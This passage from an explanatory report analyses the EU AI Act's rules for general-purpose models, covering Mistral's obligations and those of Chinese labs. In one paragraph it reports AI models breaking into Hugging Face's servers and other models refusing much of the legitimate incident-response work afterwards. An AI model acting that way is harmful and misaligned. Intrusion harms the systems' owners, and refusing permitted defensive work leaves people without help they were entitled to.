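Signatories can also join a Taskforce that the AI Office set up in February 2026 and chairs. Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that most of them did. Members discuss how to apply the Code and can comment on guidance the AI Office is preparing. The Office must convene them at least once a year, and it publishes a member list and short meeting summaries.

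CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the Taskforce's 17 July meeting, which covered two matters of particular interest to open-weight developers.

One was "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies' safety frameworks include so that they can go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Moonshot, which was not entitled to attend the meeting, used similar reasoning when it defended Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that the model did not extend the frontier of hacking ability.

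The AI Office also presented ways of analysing how people use a model after deployment, as evidence for risk assessments. This suits companies that host their models, but developers of open weights see little of that use. It would be sensible for the open-weight members to say so before the AI Office comes to expect such evidence. Non-members can still respond to the AI Office's formal public consultations, but a draft usually exists by then.

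### Refusing to sign and not signing

Meta is the only large developer known to have publicly refused the whole Code. In July 2025 it said that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI publicly refused part of the Code, and TechInformed reported that it criticised that part for "overreach".

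The European Commission's list of August 2025 and the later versions described above don't include the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu. None of the seven seems to have announced that it wouldn't sign, criticised the text or said that it was considering signing. Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, isn't on the list either, so Chinese labs aren't the only developers absent without explanation.

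These companies should not be described as having rejected the Code, which has no signing deadline and is still open to them. A company can meet its duties under the Act without signing, so not having signed does not imply a breach.

### The other code, on labelling AI-generated content

Reports of a much longer list of signatories that includes a Chinese company refer to a different document, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content. It covers the duties in Article 50 of the Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

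| | The Code | The labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | AI-generated content (Article 50) |
| Listed signatories | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (9 September 2026) | 266 (18 November 2026) |
| Chinese companies | None | Lenovo, but none of the seven labs above |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Who examines those that do not sign | The AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |

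The labelling code had about 190 signatories at the end of July 2026, and the European Commission counted 266 by mid-November. The number is high because organisations that only use AI can also sign. Those that have signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

Huxiu reported in August that Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among the signatories. Lenovo mainly makes computers, and its signature gives no information about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trains a model. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed both codes. Like Meta, Multiverse Computing signed only the labelling code.

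Article 50 applies to open-weight developers too, because the open-source exemption does not cover it. If DeepSeek offers a chatbot in Europe, it must tell people that they are talking to an AI and mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated, whatever licence the underlying model has.

### Why are the Chinese labs absent?

Chinese firms have joined other voluntary codes, which is evidence against the explanation that they dislike such codes in general. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi were among 20 founders of a November 2026 convention on AI agents, which covers areas including security and user protection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu took part in an earlier pact on personal data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)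 examined earlier commitments by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, and thought such common ground might offer an informal route to international rules.

A Chinese company may find it hard to refuse a domestic pact, though, such as the November convention, which was led by a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhipu's signature on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised in Seoul in 2024, is better evidence that a Chinese lab will sign a foreign text. But no regulator enforces those commitments.

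The labs may also have little to gain from signing. For an exempt model such as DeepSeek-R1, the Code helps only with the copyright policy. This explanation is inferred from the law, and no lab has made a statement supporting it. It also doesn't explain why the European developers Pleias, LINAGORA and Almawave signed, since they publish models under the same kind of licence. They may have signed because they sell to European customers who care about the Code.

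The argument is even weaker for Moonshot, because its K3.1 Pro is probably above the systemic-risk threshold and would come under all three chapters. The argument also doesn't fit Alibaba, which sells access to models whose weights it keeps private.

Zhang Ying, the legal commentator who wrote the Huxiu article, gives a more political explanation. Chinese authorities have begun to treat the best models as strategic assets. A Chinese company that runs its model on European servers may already need to check whether it requires an export licence or a security assessment for data leaving China. Zhang argues that if a lab signed an EU code and promoted its open weights in Europe, China might restrict their release sooner. If the lab didn't sign, it would face individual scrutiny in Europe and lose any influence over the rules.

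Zhang, who wrote about the labelling code, presents the dilemma as only a possible reason and quotes no lab. The second half of the argument has some support. EU authorities do assess non-signatories' measures individually, though Zhang's claim that regulators see these companies as high-risk goes further than the Commission's statements. Signatories also get an earlier say through the Taskforce.

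The first half is harder to believe. Signing the Code transfers no technology, and the Chinese government would surely pay more attention to Moonshot's worldwide release of K3.1 Pro than to its signature. Lenovo's signature doesn't settle the question, because Lenovo has no frontier weights for the government to worry about.

Copyright is another possible reason, though no evidence links it to the Chinese labs' decisions. A lab whose web crawlers have broken the Copyright chapter's rules might prefer not to promise to follow them, but American companies facing lawsuits over their training data signed the same chapter.

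For DeepSeek and Alibaba's open Qwen models, the most plausible of these reasons is that signing would bring little benefit. Moonshot would benefit more, and any explanation of its decision is a guess.

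## What do the rules mean for Mistral?

For most of Mistral's open models, the Act requires only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Anyone can also download the weights of Mistral Large 4, the company's newest and largest model, but its licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, and its training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP. If so, Mistral has every duty in Chapter V for this model except appointing an EU representative, which it doesn't need because it is French.

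### Current models and their duties

In mid-November 2026, Mistral's *Models Overview* listed five generalist models of its own: Large 4, Small 4 and three sizes of Ministral 3. All five have open weights. The page also listed models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, which Mistral hosts but did not develop.

Most of the models Mistral now keeps closed are specialised. It publishes no weights for Codestral, which writes code, or for its Embed and Moderation models, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*.

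The release dates below come mainly from *Models*, an index on Mistral's legal site. The duties are inferred from the licences and from estimates of training compute.

| Model | First release | Weights | Duties (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | January 2025 | Closed | All of Article 53, if it counts as general-purpose; August 2027 deadline for versions of the original model |
| Voxtral Small, which takes spoken input | July 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary, by August 2027 |
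| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | December 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Open, modified MIT | At least the copyright policy and summary; the rest depends on the licence |
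| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Open, restrictive licence | All of Article 53, and probably Articles 52 and 55 |

Mistral lists Large 3 and Medium 3.5 as deprecated, but that list covers only its hosted service. On its legal site, Mistral still marks Large 3 as active and classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model".

Mistral probably has no duties under Chapter V for several of its closed models. Its document reader, transcription models and text-to-speech models each do one narrow job, like the transcription model the Commission uses as an example of what falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

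Mistral also supplies some customers with weights that it does not publish. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* require these customers to keep the weights highly confidential and report any leak immediately. A model available only in this way does not qualify for the exemption, because its parameters aren't public.

### Why Large 4 has the most duties

Large 4 has a modified MIT licence that permits most commercial use. However, companies that sell access to models, known as "model as a service" businesses, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). A bank can run the model internally, and a software company can build it into a product's features, but a cloud provider can't offer it through an API without Mistral's agreement.

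The Guidelines deny the open-source exemption to licences that require a separate commercial licence for specific uses, as Large 4's does. A safety purpose might have made the restriction acceptable, but it has none, since it depends on the user's line of business. Companies that build on Large 4 are therefore entitled to documentation from Mistral, which they could not demand for Large 3.

The compute estimate is less certain. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, over roughly two months according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. For 60 days, the hardware method gives

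3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × U ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 × U

where U is the share of the peak speed that Mistral actually achieved. The total passes 10^25 FLOP if U is above about 20 per cent. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its own example, though large mixture-of-experts models often achieve less.

The architecture method is less conclusive. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, similar to what DeepSeek used for V4. Reinforcement learning adds to either estimate, and Mistral did three more weeks of it after the preview. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though this is less certain than for Kimi K3.

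If it is, Mistral has a better case than Moonshot for contesting the classification. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. It is hard to argue that a model with less than half the leaders' score matches the most advanced ones. The Commission might point instead to hacking skill, since Mistral advertised the preview as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. Mistral would still have to meet the full duties until the Commission accepted its arguments.

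The outcome will also affect later products. Mistral plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4. If it makes them by training Large 4 further, the Commission would regard them as versions of the same model and count all of Large 4's compute towards theirs.

### Older models with a 2027 deadline

Mistral's index lists 42 model families, 27 of them dated before 2 August 2025. These include Mistral 7B, both Mixtral models, Large 1 and 2, Medium 1 and 3, Small 1 to 3, Pixtral, Magistral and the first Devstral models. Mistral has until August 2027 to bring those that count as general-purpose models into compliance. The index dates Mistral Nemo to July 2025, although the version number in Mistral's documentation suggests July 2024. The deadline is the same for both dates.

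Many of these models are no longer available through Mistral's API. The 2027 deadline may have little practical effect on closed models that nobody can use any more. But open models such as Mistral 7B remain in circulation, so their copyright policy and training summary still matter.

Mistral groups later versions of a model under the date of the first, which broadly fits the Commission's view that a model keeps its deadline throughout its life. Magistral Small 1.2, for instance, came out in September 2025 but belongs to a family from June. However, the Commission goes by the pre-training run rather than the name. Medium 3.5 has no entry in the index, and the nearest one covers Medium 3.0 "and subsequent versions" from May 2025. If Mistral pre-trained Medium 3.5 from scratch, Mistral's duties for that model began with its release in 2026.

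### What Mistral has published

The index links to technical documentation for each family, and the Large 3 page has a documentation file that anyone can download. Under the exemption, Mistral doesn't have to prepare documentation for that model, so it seems to be doing more than the rules require.

Information about training data is harder to find, even though the duty to publish a summary of it has applied to Large 3 since its release. Nvidia's page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, has the same gap that the European Open Source AI Index found, with every entry about the training dataset marked "Undisclosed".

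The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of zero on disclosing its main sources of user data. Mistral does explain in its terms that it can train on conversations from free, Pro and Student subscriptions unless the user opts out. It can also train on feedback and material flagged in moderation. This information belongs in the training summary.

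These outside assessments do not prove that Mistral has failed to publish a summary, since one might be among the files on its legal site. But a summary does not serve its purpose if outsiders looking for training data can't find it. In the notice accompanying the template, the Commission asks providers to publish the summary on their website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it.

Mistral does not appear to have published its copyright policy, and it doesn't have to.

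Mistral also seems not to have published a safety and security framework. This is more surprising, because it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework by the February 2025 Paris summit, including the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The framework that the Code requires goes to the AI Office, so Mistral may have submitted one for Large 4 without publishing it, or it may have concluded that the model has no systemic risk.

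### Does Mistral have a test for releasing weights?

Mistral does not appear to have published a criterion for when it will release or withhold weights. The closest is a page of child-safety commitments, where it promises to "responsibly host models". The page sets no threshold for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

The release of Large 4 gives some idea of Mistral's practice. It opened a preview API on 6 October 2026 and held back the weights while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model. The testers' version had "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", which is close to the Code's requirement to test a model with few safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. Outsiders therefore can't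 judge how independent the testers were.

The weights followed on 29 October. By then the model had changed considerably, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, had risen from 28 to 41 per cent. If Large 4 has systemic risk, Mistral's report to the AI Office was due on 6 October, since the preview was a public, paid service. Mistral's index also dates the release to 6 October. If the model has systemic risk, the company would also have had to update its assessment before publishing the stronger version.

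Mistral reported, as evidence of safety, that the final model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests. This was the highest rate it had measured among open models, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the figure does not show how much harm the model could do without them.

Cornelißen reports that Mistral also acknowledged observing, since the preview, that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company planned to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Those changes won't reach copies already downloaded. Mistral may have judged the risk acceptable before the release, as the Code requires, but it hasn't published its reasoning.

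Mistral mainly argues that defenders need a model that won't refuse their requests or become unavailable. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes two incidents that support this. In June, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic's models then refused to do much of the work of responding, and Hugging Face's team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

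Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". That is valuable to a hospital or bank that depends on the model, but it also creates the risk the Code addresses, because Mistral can't cut off a criminal group either.

### From opposing binding rules to signing the Code

Mistral was a few months old when it joined the debate over the Act. In autumn 2023, EU negotiators were considering binding duties for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and in a joint paper that November they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties.

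Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the Act should remain a product safety law. He compared models to programming languages, which people can use to build almost anything, and wanted the duties to fall on companies that make applications. He argued that those companies would then demand safe and controllable models from their suppliers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the law could kill the company.

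Mensch's argument works best when the public uses a model through a company's product. It works less well for open weights, because someone who downloads a model to write exploits has no product for a safety regulator to inspect.

The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but suited Mistral fairly well. The heavier duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and open-source models below that level were exempt from most of the paperwork. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating more strictly than its competitors, and France withheld its support until early February 2024.

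Later that month, Mistral released its first Large model, but not its weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said that regulators had been tricked. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, argued that European start-ups had helped large American companies weaken the law.

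The criticism is partly fair, because lawmakers had heard a lot about protecting an independent, open European champion. But Mistral had never published everything. Its index lists both the open Mixtral 8x7B and the API-only Medium 1 as released on 11 December 2023, days after the compromise. Mistral has also kept releasing open models since the Microsoft deal.

In July 2025, Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Their letter covered the rules for high-risk systems as well as those for general-purpose models, which were due to start applying the following month. The signatories wanted time for simpler rules and workable guidance. The Commission refused, and the Omnibus later postponed only the high-risk rules.

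The Code came out a week after the letter, and Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign. Critics can fairly say that Mistral supports the rules in public while trying to delay them. Mistral does not seem to have explained how the two decisions fit together, but a company can want a law postponed and still prepare to comply with it. Signing also brought a year of leniency, when the rules required little more than a copyright policy and a training summary for most of Mistral's open models.

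Mistral has since shifted its public argument towards European independence. In the foreword to a policy paper, its chief executive warns of Europe's reliance on "foreign dominance" in technology. This concern is a reason to want a strong European developer, but it doesn't settle what that developer should have to show before publishing a model like Large 4.

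## How do the rules reach DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese labs?

A Chinese lab that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties as Mistral, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU unless the open-source exemption covers the model. DeepSeek may not need a representative, depending on how much compute it used to train V4. Alibaba needs one for any closed model it offers in the EU, and Moonshot very probably needs one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

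The labs also have to consider Chinese regulation. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI technology, although the draft is fairly lenient towards open releases.

### When is a Chinese model on the EU market?

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page. DeepSeek can therefore be covered without having an office, an employee or a server in Europe.

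Two exceptions in the same article don't help a lab that releases open weights. The first covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a company can't claim it for weights it licenses for all uses. The second exempts free and open-source releases from the Act, but only if they are AI systems. Uploaded weights are a model, so whoever releases them has to rely on the narrower exemption in Articles 53 and 54.

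The Act's territorial reach is hardest to determine for downloads. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and developers around the world could then use and copy them, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. A lab could argue that a worldwide upload is not aimed at Europe. The Commission's Blue Guide gives that argument some support, because its test for online offers depends on signs that they target people in the EU. The argument becomes weak once the lab also sells API access to European customers.

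The European Commission's Guidelines also cover labs whose models reach the EU through another company's product. For example, a lab might supply a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Germany. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the app is sold there, with the lab as its provider, unless the lab has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". A lab that publishes weights for everyone and never mentions Europe has not excluded the EU in this way.

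Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model from December 2024, states that it does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Such a clause moves the provider's duties to whoever brings the model into Europe in a product, and gives European developers no permission to use the weights.

A lab's own API, website or app clearly counts, even if the servers are in China. The Guidelines add two less obvious routes onto the EU market:

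- copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- using a model internally, if the process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

Under the second, a Chinese shopping site could become the provider of a model it has never released, for instance by using it to decide which European sellers to suspend.

Other companies, including Mistral, also host Chinese models without becoming their providers. The Act gives importers and distributors duties for finished AI systems from outside the EU, but the law firm Freshfields points out that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. A European cloud company can therefore offer a Chinese model without first checking that the lab has done its paperwork. The only private party in Europe with a legal duty to check is the lab's authorised representative, if it has one.

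### What the authorised representative does

Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint the representative in writing before it places the model on the market. The representative can be a person or a firm but must be established in the EU, so a lab with a European subsidiary could appoint that. The written mandate must give the representative the power to:

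- verify that the lab has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model's release, together with the lab's contact details;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, when it makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action they take over the model, including when the model is part of someone else's product.

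The AI Office may deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the lab. The Office can also ask for a copy of the mandate in an official EU language.

A firm in Dublin that represents a Chinese lab has to see the technical file and form a view on whether the lab has complied, not just provide a postal address. The lab must enable the firm to do this. For labs that guard their training methods closely, giving this access may be harder than paying the firm's fee.

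The representative must end the mandate if it considers, "or has reason to consider", that the lab is acting contrary to its obligations. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why. Article 54 does not limit this duty to serious breaches or give the lab time to correct a mistake. On a literal reading, one missing training summary would require the representative to resign, though a sensible representative would presumably ask for the summary first.

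The rule covers problems the representative had reason to notice as well as those it concluded existed, which gives it a reason not to ignore them. But the lab chooses and pays its representative, and a firm that resigned at the first sign of trouble would soon have few clients. The threat of resignation probably works best against a lab that wants to keep selling in Europe, because the lab would need a new representative before its next release and the AI Office would already know why the old one resigned.

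### Why a free model can still need a representative

Providers of exempt open models don't have to appoint a representative. This makes sense because much of the representative's work is checking and storing a technical file that those providers don't have to prepare.

The open-source exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, so its provider must keep technical documentation and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The AI Office also needs someone in Europe it can contact about risks and incidents, even when the weights are free.

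A lab must appoint the representative before releasing a model, but the model may acquire systemic-risk status after release, through further training or a Commission decision. Article 54 does not deal with this case. The best the lab could do is appoint a representative as soon as the status changed, and a careful lab would have a firm ready when its planned compute came near 10^25 FLOP.

The Article 54(6) exemption from appointing a representative only makes sense if it applies model by model. It covers "providers of general-purpose AI models" released under a free licence, which a lab with one open model could read as excusing it completely. That reading would let a company publish a small open model and then sell closed ones in Europe without a representative.

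The AI Office seems to take the appointment of a representative seriously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects providers to have a representative by now. His firm, Prighter, sells representation, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation.

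### A data-protection representative is someone else

Several EU laws require foreign companies to name a contact in Europe. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices among them. A European address in a lab's privacy policy therefore does not necessarily mean that the lab has named a contact for the AI Act.

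A lab's existing GDPR representative usually won't meet the AI Act's requirement for an authorised representative. A GDPR representative deals with data-protection authorities and with people who want to know what a company holds about them, while an AI Act representative deals with the AI Office and checks documentation about a model. One firm can do both jobs, but a GDPR mandate does not include the powers that Article 54 requires.

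A lab may also need a representative under only one of the two laws. A lab that runs a free chatbot for Europeans on an exempt open model will probably need one under the GDPR but not the AI Act. If a lab only publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk and offers no service, it could need just an AI Act representative.

### What each lab owes

The table lists the five labs' obligations, as inferred from their licences and estimates of their training compute. It does not record which documents the labs have produced.

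| Lab and model | AI Act representative | Copyright policy and training summary | Safety duties under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | By August 2027 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | Depends on compute, if the licence is free | Since release | Depends on compute |
| Alibaba, open Qwen3 models | No | By August 2027 | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B | By August 2027 | By August 2027 | Probably not |
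| Alibaba, closed models first offered in Europe since August 2025 | Yes | Since release | Depends on compute |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Probably not | By August 2027 | Probably not |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Probably | Since release | Probably |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Depends on licence and compute | Since release | Depends on compute |
| MiniMax-M2 | No | Since release | No |

The training summary is a good place to start when checking a lab, because it has to be public. If a thorough search finds no summary for a model released after 2 August 2025, that is some evidence of a breach.

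A lab need not publish its copyright policy or safety framework, and Article 54 does not require it to publish its representative's name. If a search finds none of these, the lab may still have complied.

**DeepSeek** has the simplest range of models because it publishes the weights of the main models it hosts. As long as those models stay exempt, its chatbot and API add no documentation duties under Chapter V. The main question is whether V4's cumulative compute passed 10^25 FLOP. If it did, DeepSeek needed a representative before the first European user could reach the model, and had to notify the AI Office even earlier.

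**Alibaba** is the clearest case for a representative. It sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, and these have no exemption, so the answer does not depend on an estimate of compute. Of these labs, it also has the most visible industrial customer in Europe. Huxiu reported that Siemens was extending its work with Alibaba's cloud business and building Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal. If Alibaba installed a private version on Siemens's machines, the Commission would regard that as placing the model on the market.

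**Moonshot** probably has the most to do to comply. It had to appoint a representative for K3 before anyone in Europe could use the model through the app or API, regardless of when the weights became available for download. Its published figures on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would be useful evidence in a safety framework, but they don't replace one.

**Z.ai** had released the weights of GLM-5.3 by 22 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, was probably below the compute threshold. But GLM-5.3 led the open models in Epoch AI's comparison of cyber capability, so the Commission could consider designating it regardless of its compute. Z.ai also promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but whether it has kept that promise is a separate matter from the Act.

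**MiniMax** is well clear of the threshold with M2, an open model from October 2025 that uses about 10 billion parameters for each token. It would reach 10^25 FLOP only after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 10 billion) ≈ 167 trillion tokens

which is several times what other labs use. A newer and larger model would need its own calculation. The company's Hailuo video generator may matter more here. Models that turn text into video can count as general-purpose, and MiniMax keeps Hailuo's weights private, so a version first offered to Europeans since August 2025 would need a representative and full documentation.

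### The export controls China has proposed

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce was leading the talks and that Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance were involved. Nothing had been decided, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

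On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries followed with a formal proposal to revise the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Restricted technology can be exported with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or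 core government work.

Open releases get favourable treatment. Technology that is already public, through open-sourcing or academic papers, stays outside the controls. For new open-source releases the ministry proposes automatic licences, so that a lab could publish more or less as soon as it had filed the form. A ministry spokesperson also explained, in answers that Xinhua reported, how the rules would apply to companies serving customers abroad. They fit together with the AI Act in an odd way:

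| How the model reaches Europe | AI Act | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public download of the weights | On the EU market; the exemption is available | An export, but with an automatic licence |
| The lab's own API, app or website | On the EU market; no exemption if the weights are private | Not an export of the model |
| A restricted model installed on a customer's machines in Europe | On the EU market; no exemption if the weights are private | An export that needs a licence |
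| A restricted model on the lab's own cloud in Europe | On the EU market; no exemption if the weights are private | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |

The automatic licences presumably apply only to restricted technology, since banned technology can't be licensed, so much depends on how a model is classified. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that "core" large models would be banned and "important" ones restricted. It is not clear which group a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would belong to. The ministry says most of the listed technologies have specific technical limits, which should make classification easier.

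Labs already have to register some exports while they wait for the final catalogue. The interim rule in the announcement, which Xinhua reprinted, applies to anyone who licenses a listed technology for use abroad. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce explained that exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, within this period, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reported. An open licence allows use abroad, so if the technology is on the list, Moonshot had to register before publishing the weights. The form requires the recipient, the country and the price, details that don't fit a free download well.

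There is no evidence that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skill because of the draft. The draft came out eight days before K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot must have filtered the training data before then. Moonshot could have known what was coming, since the ministry says it consulted major companies in advance.

### Could a lab obey both governments?

Chinese labs can comply with both the EU AI Act and the Chinese draft for most open models. The Act requires a copyright policy and a training summary for an exempt model, and the published part of the Chinese draft doesn't forbid either.

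Compliance is harder for a model with systemic risk, because the lab has to place its technical file with a representative in the EU and give it to the AI Office on request. The interim Chinese rule covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes of control, so it doesn't cover storing a description of a model with a law firm. But the ministry can add other cases by notice, and it might add detailed accounts of how a lab trained its best model.

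The AI Act would offer little help to a lab whose own government forbade it to send its documentation to the authorities. Article 53, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the authorities to keep the documentation confidential, including any trade secrets. This addresses the worry that a competitor might see the documentation, but it does not excuse the lab from sending it.

Safety testing could cause a sharper conflict. Under the Code, Moonshot would probably have to let outside evaluators test the version of K3.1 Pro that kept its hacking skill. If China classed that version as a restricted tool for finding vulnerabilities, Moonshot would need a licence to send the weights to a testing firm in Berlin. The firm could use an API instead, since the spokesperson said the controls don't cover API access to restricted models, though he didn't say the same about banned technology.

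The public training summary poses a smaller difficulty, because both Chinese officials and European authors can read it. A lab unsure whether some of its data counts as sensitive might prefer to describe its sources in very general terms, but the EU template calls for specifics.

These conflicts are possible but not likely under the October draft. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear soon, even before the ministry proposed automatic licences for them. The greater risk is that China later decides to keep the weights of its best models in the country and lets labs sell access to them. That would push labs towards the API, which China's draft does not restrict and where the AI Act is strictest. A lab would then lose the open-source exemption for each new model and need a European representative to sell it. It would still have to provide the copyright policy and training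 summary for the older weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

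## Who is responsible when a European company builds on one of these models?

The original developer normally remains the provider of the model, and the European company is responsible only for what it builds with the model. There are two main exceptions. A company that fine-tunes a model using more than about a third of the original training compute becomes the provider of the modified version. A company can also become the provider if it brings a model to Europe after the developer has excluded the EU.

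Suppose a machine maker in Stuttgart downloads Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B. The table shows four things the company might do with it.

| Use | Provider of the model | What the company owes under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Running it internally | Alibaba | Usually little, unless the use is high-risk |
| Building it into a product | Alibaba | Duties for the product, depending on its risk |
| Fine-tuning it | Alibaba, unless the company passes the one-third limit | Above the limit, a provider's duties for the modification |
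| Rehosting it for others | Alibaba | Nothing for the model, but duties for any chatbot or other product |

### Running it internally

An employer that gives its staff access to a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider, and the European Commission does not expect it to check whether the provider has complied. The Guidelines' rule on internal use doesn't make the employer the provider of an Alibaba model, because Alibaba had already placed the model on the market by publishing the weights.

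The company has more obligations if it uses the model for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. If it builds its own ranking tool around the weights, it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if only its HR department uses the tool. If it buys a finished tool, it is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, and must assign competent, trained people to oversee the tool. These rules apply from 2 December 2027.

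Two EU bodies already run Chinese models. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is studying the capabilities, limits and risks of Chinese, American and European models. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. Testing a published model does not make either body its provider. The tests are not an endorsement either, since the Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work.

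### Building it into a product

If the Stuttgart company puts Qwen3 into software it sells, Alibaba is still the provider of the model, but the company is the provider of the AI system. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that obligations can apply at both levels. Alibaba's duties do not relieve the company of its own.

Those duties depend on what the product does:

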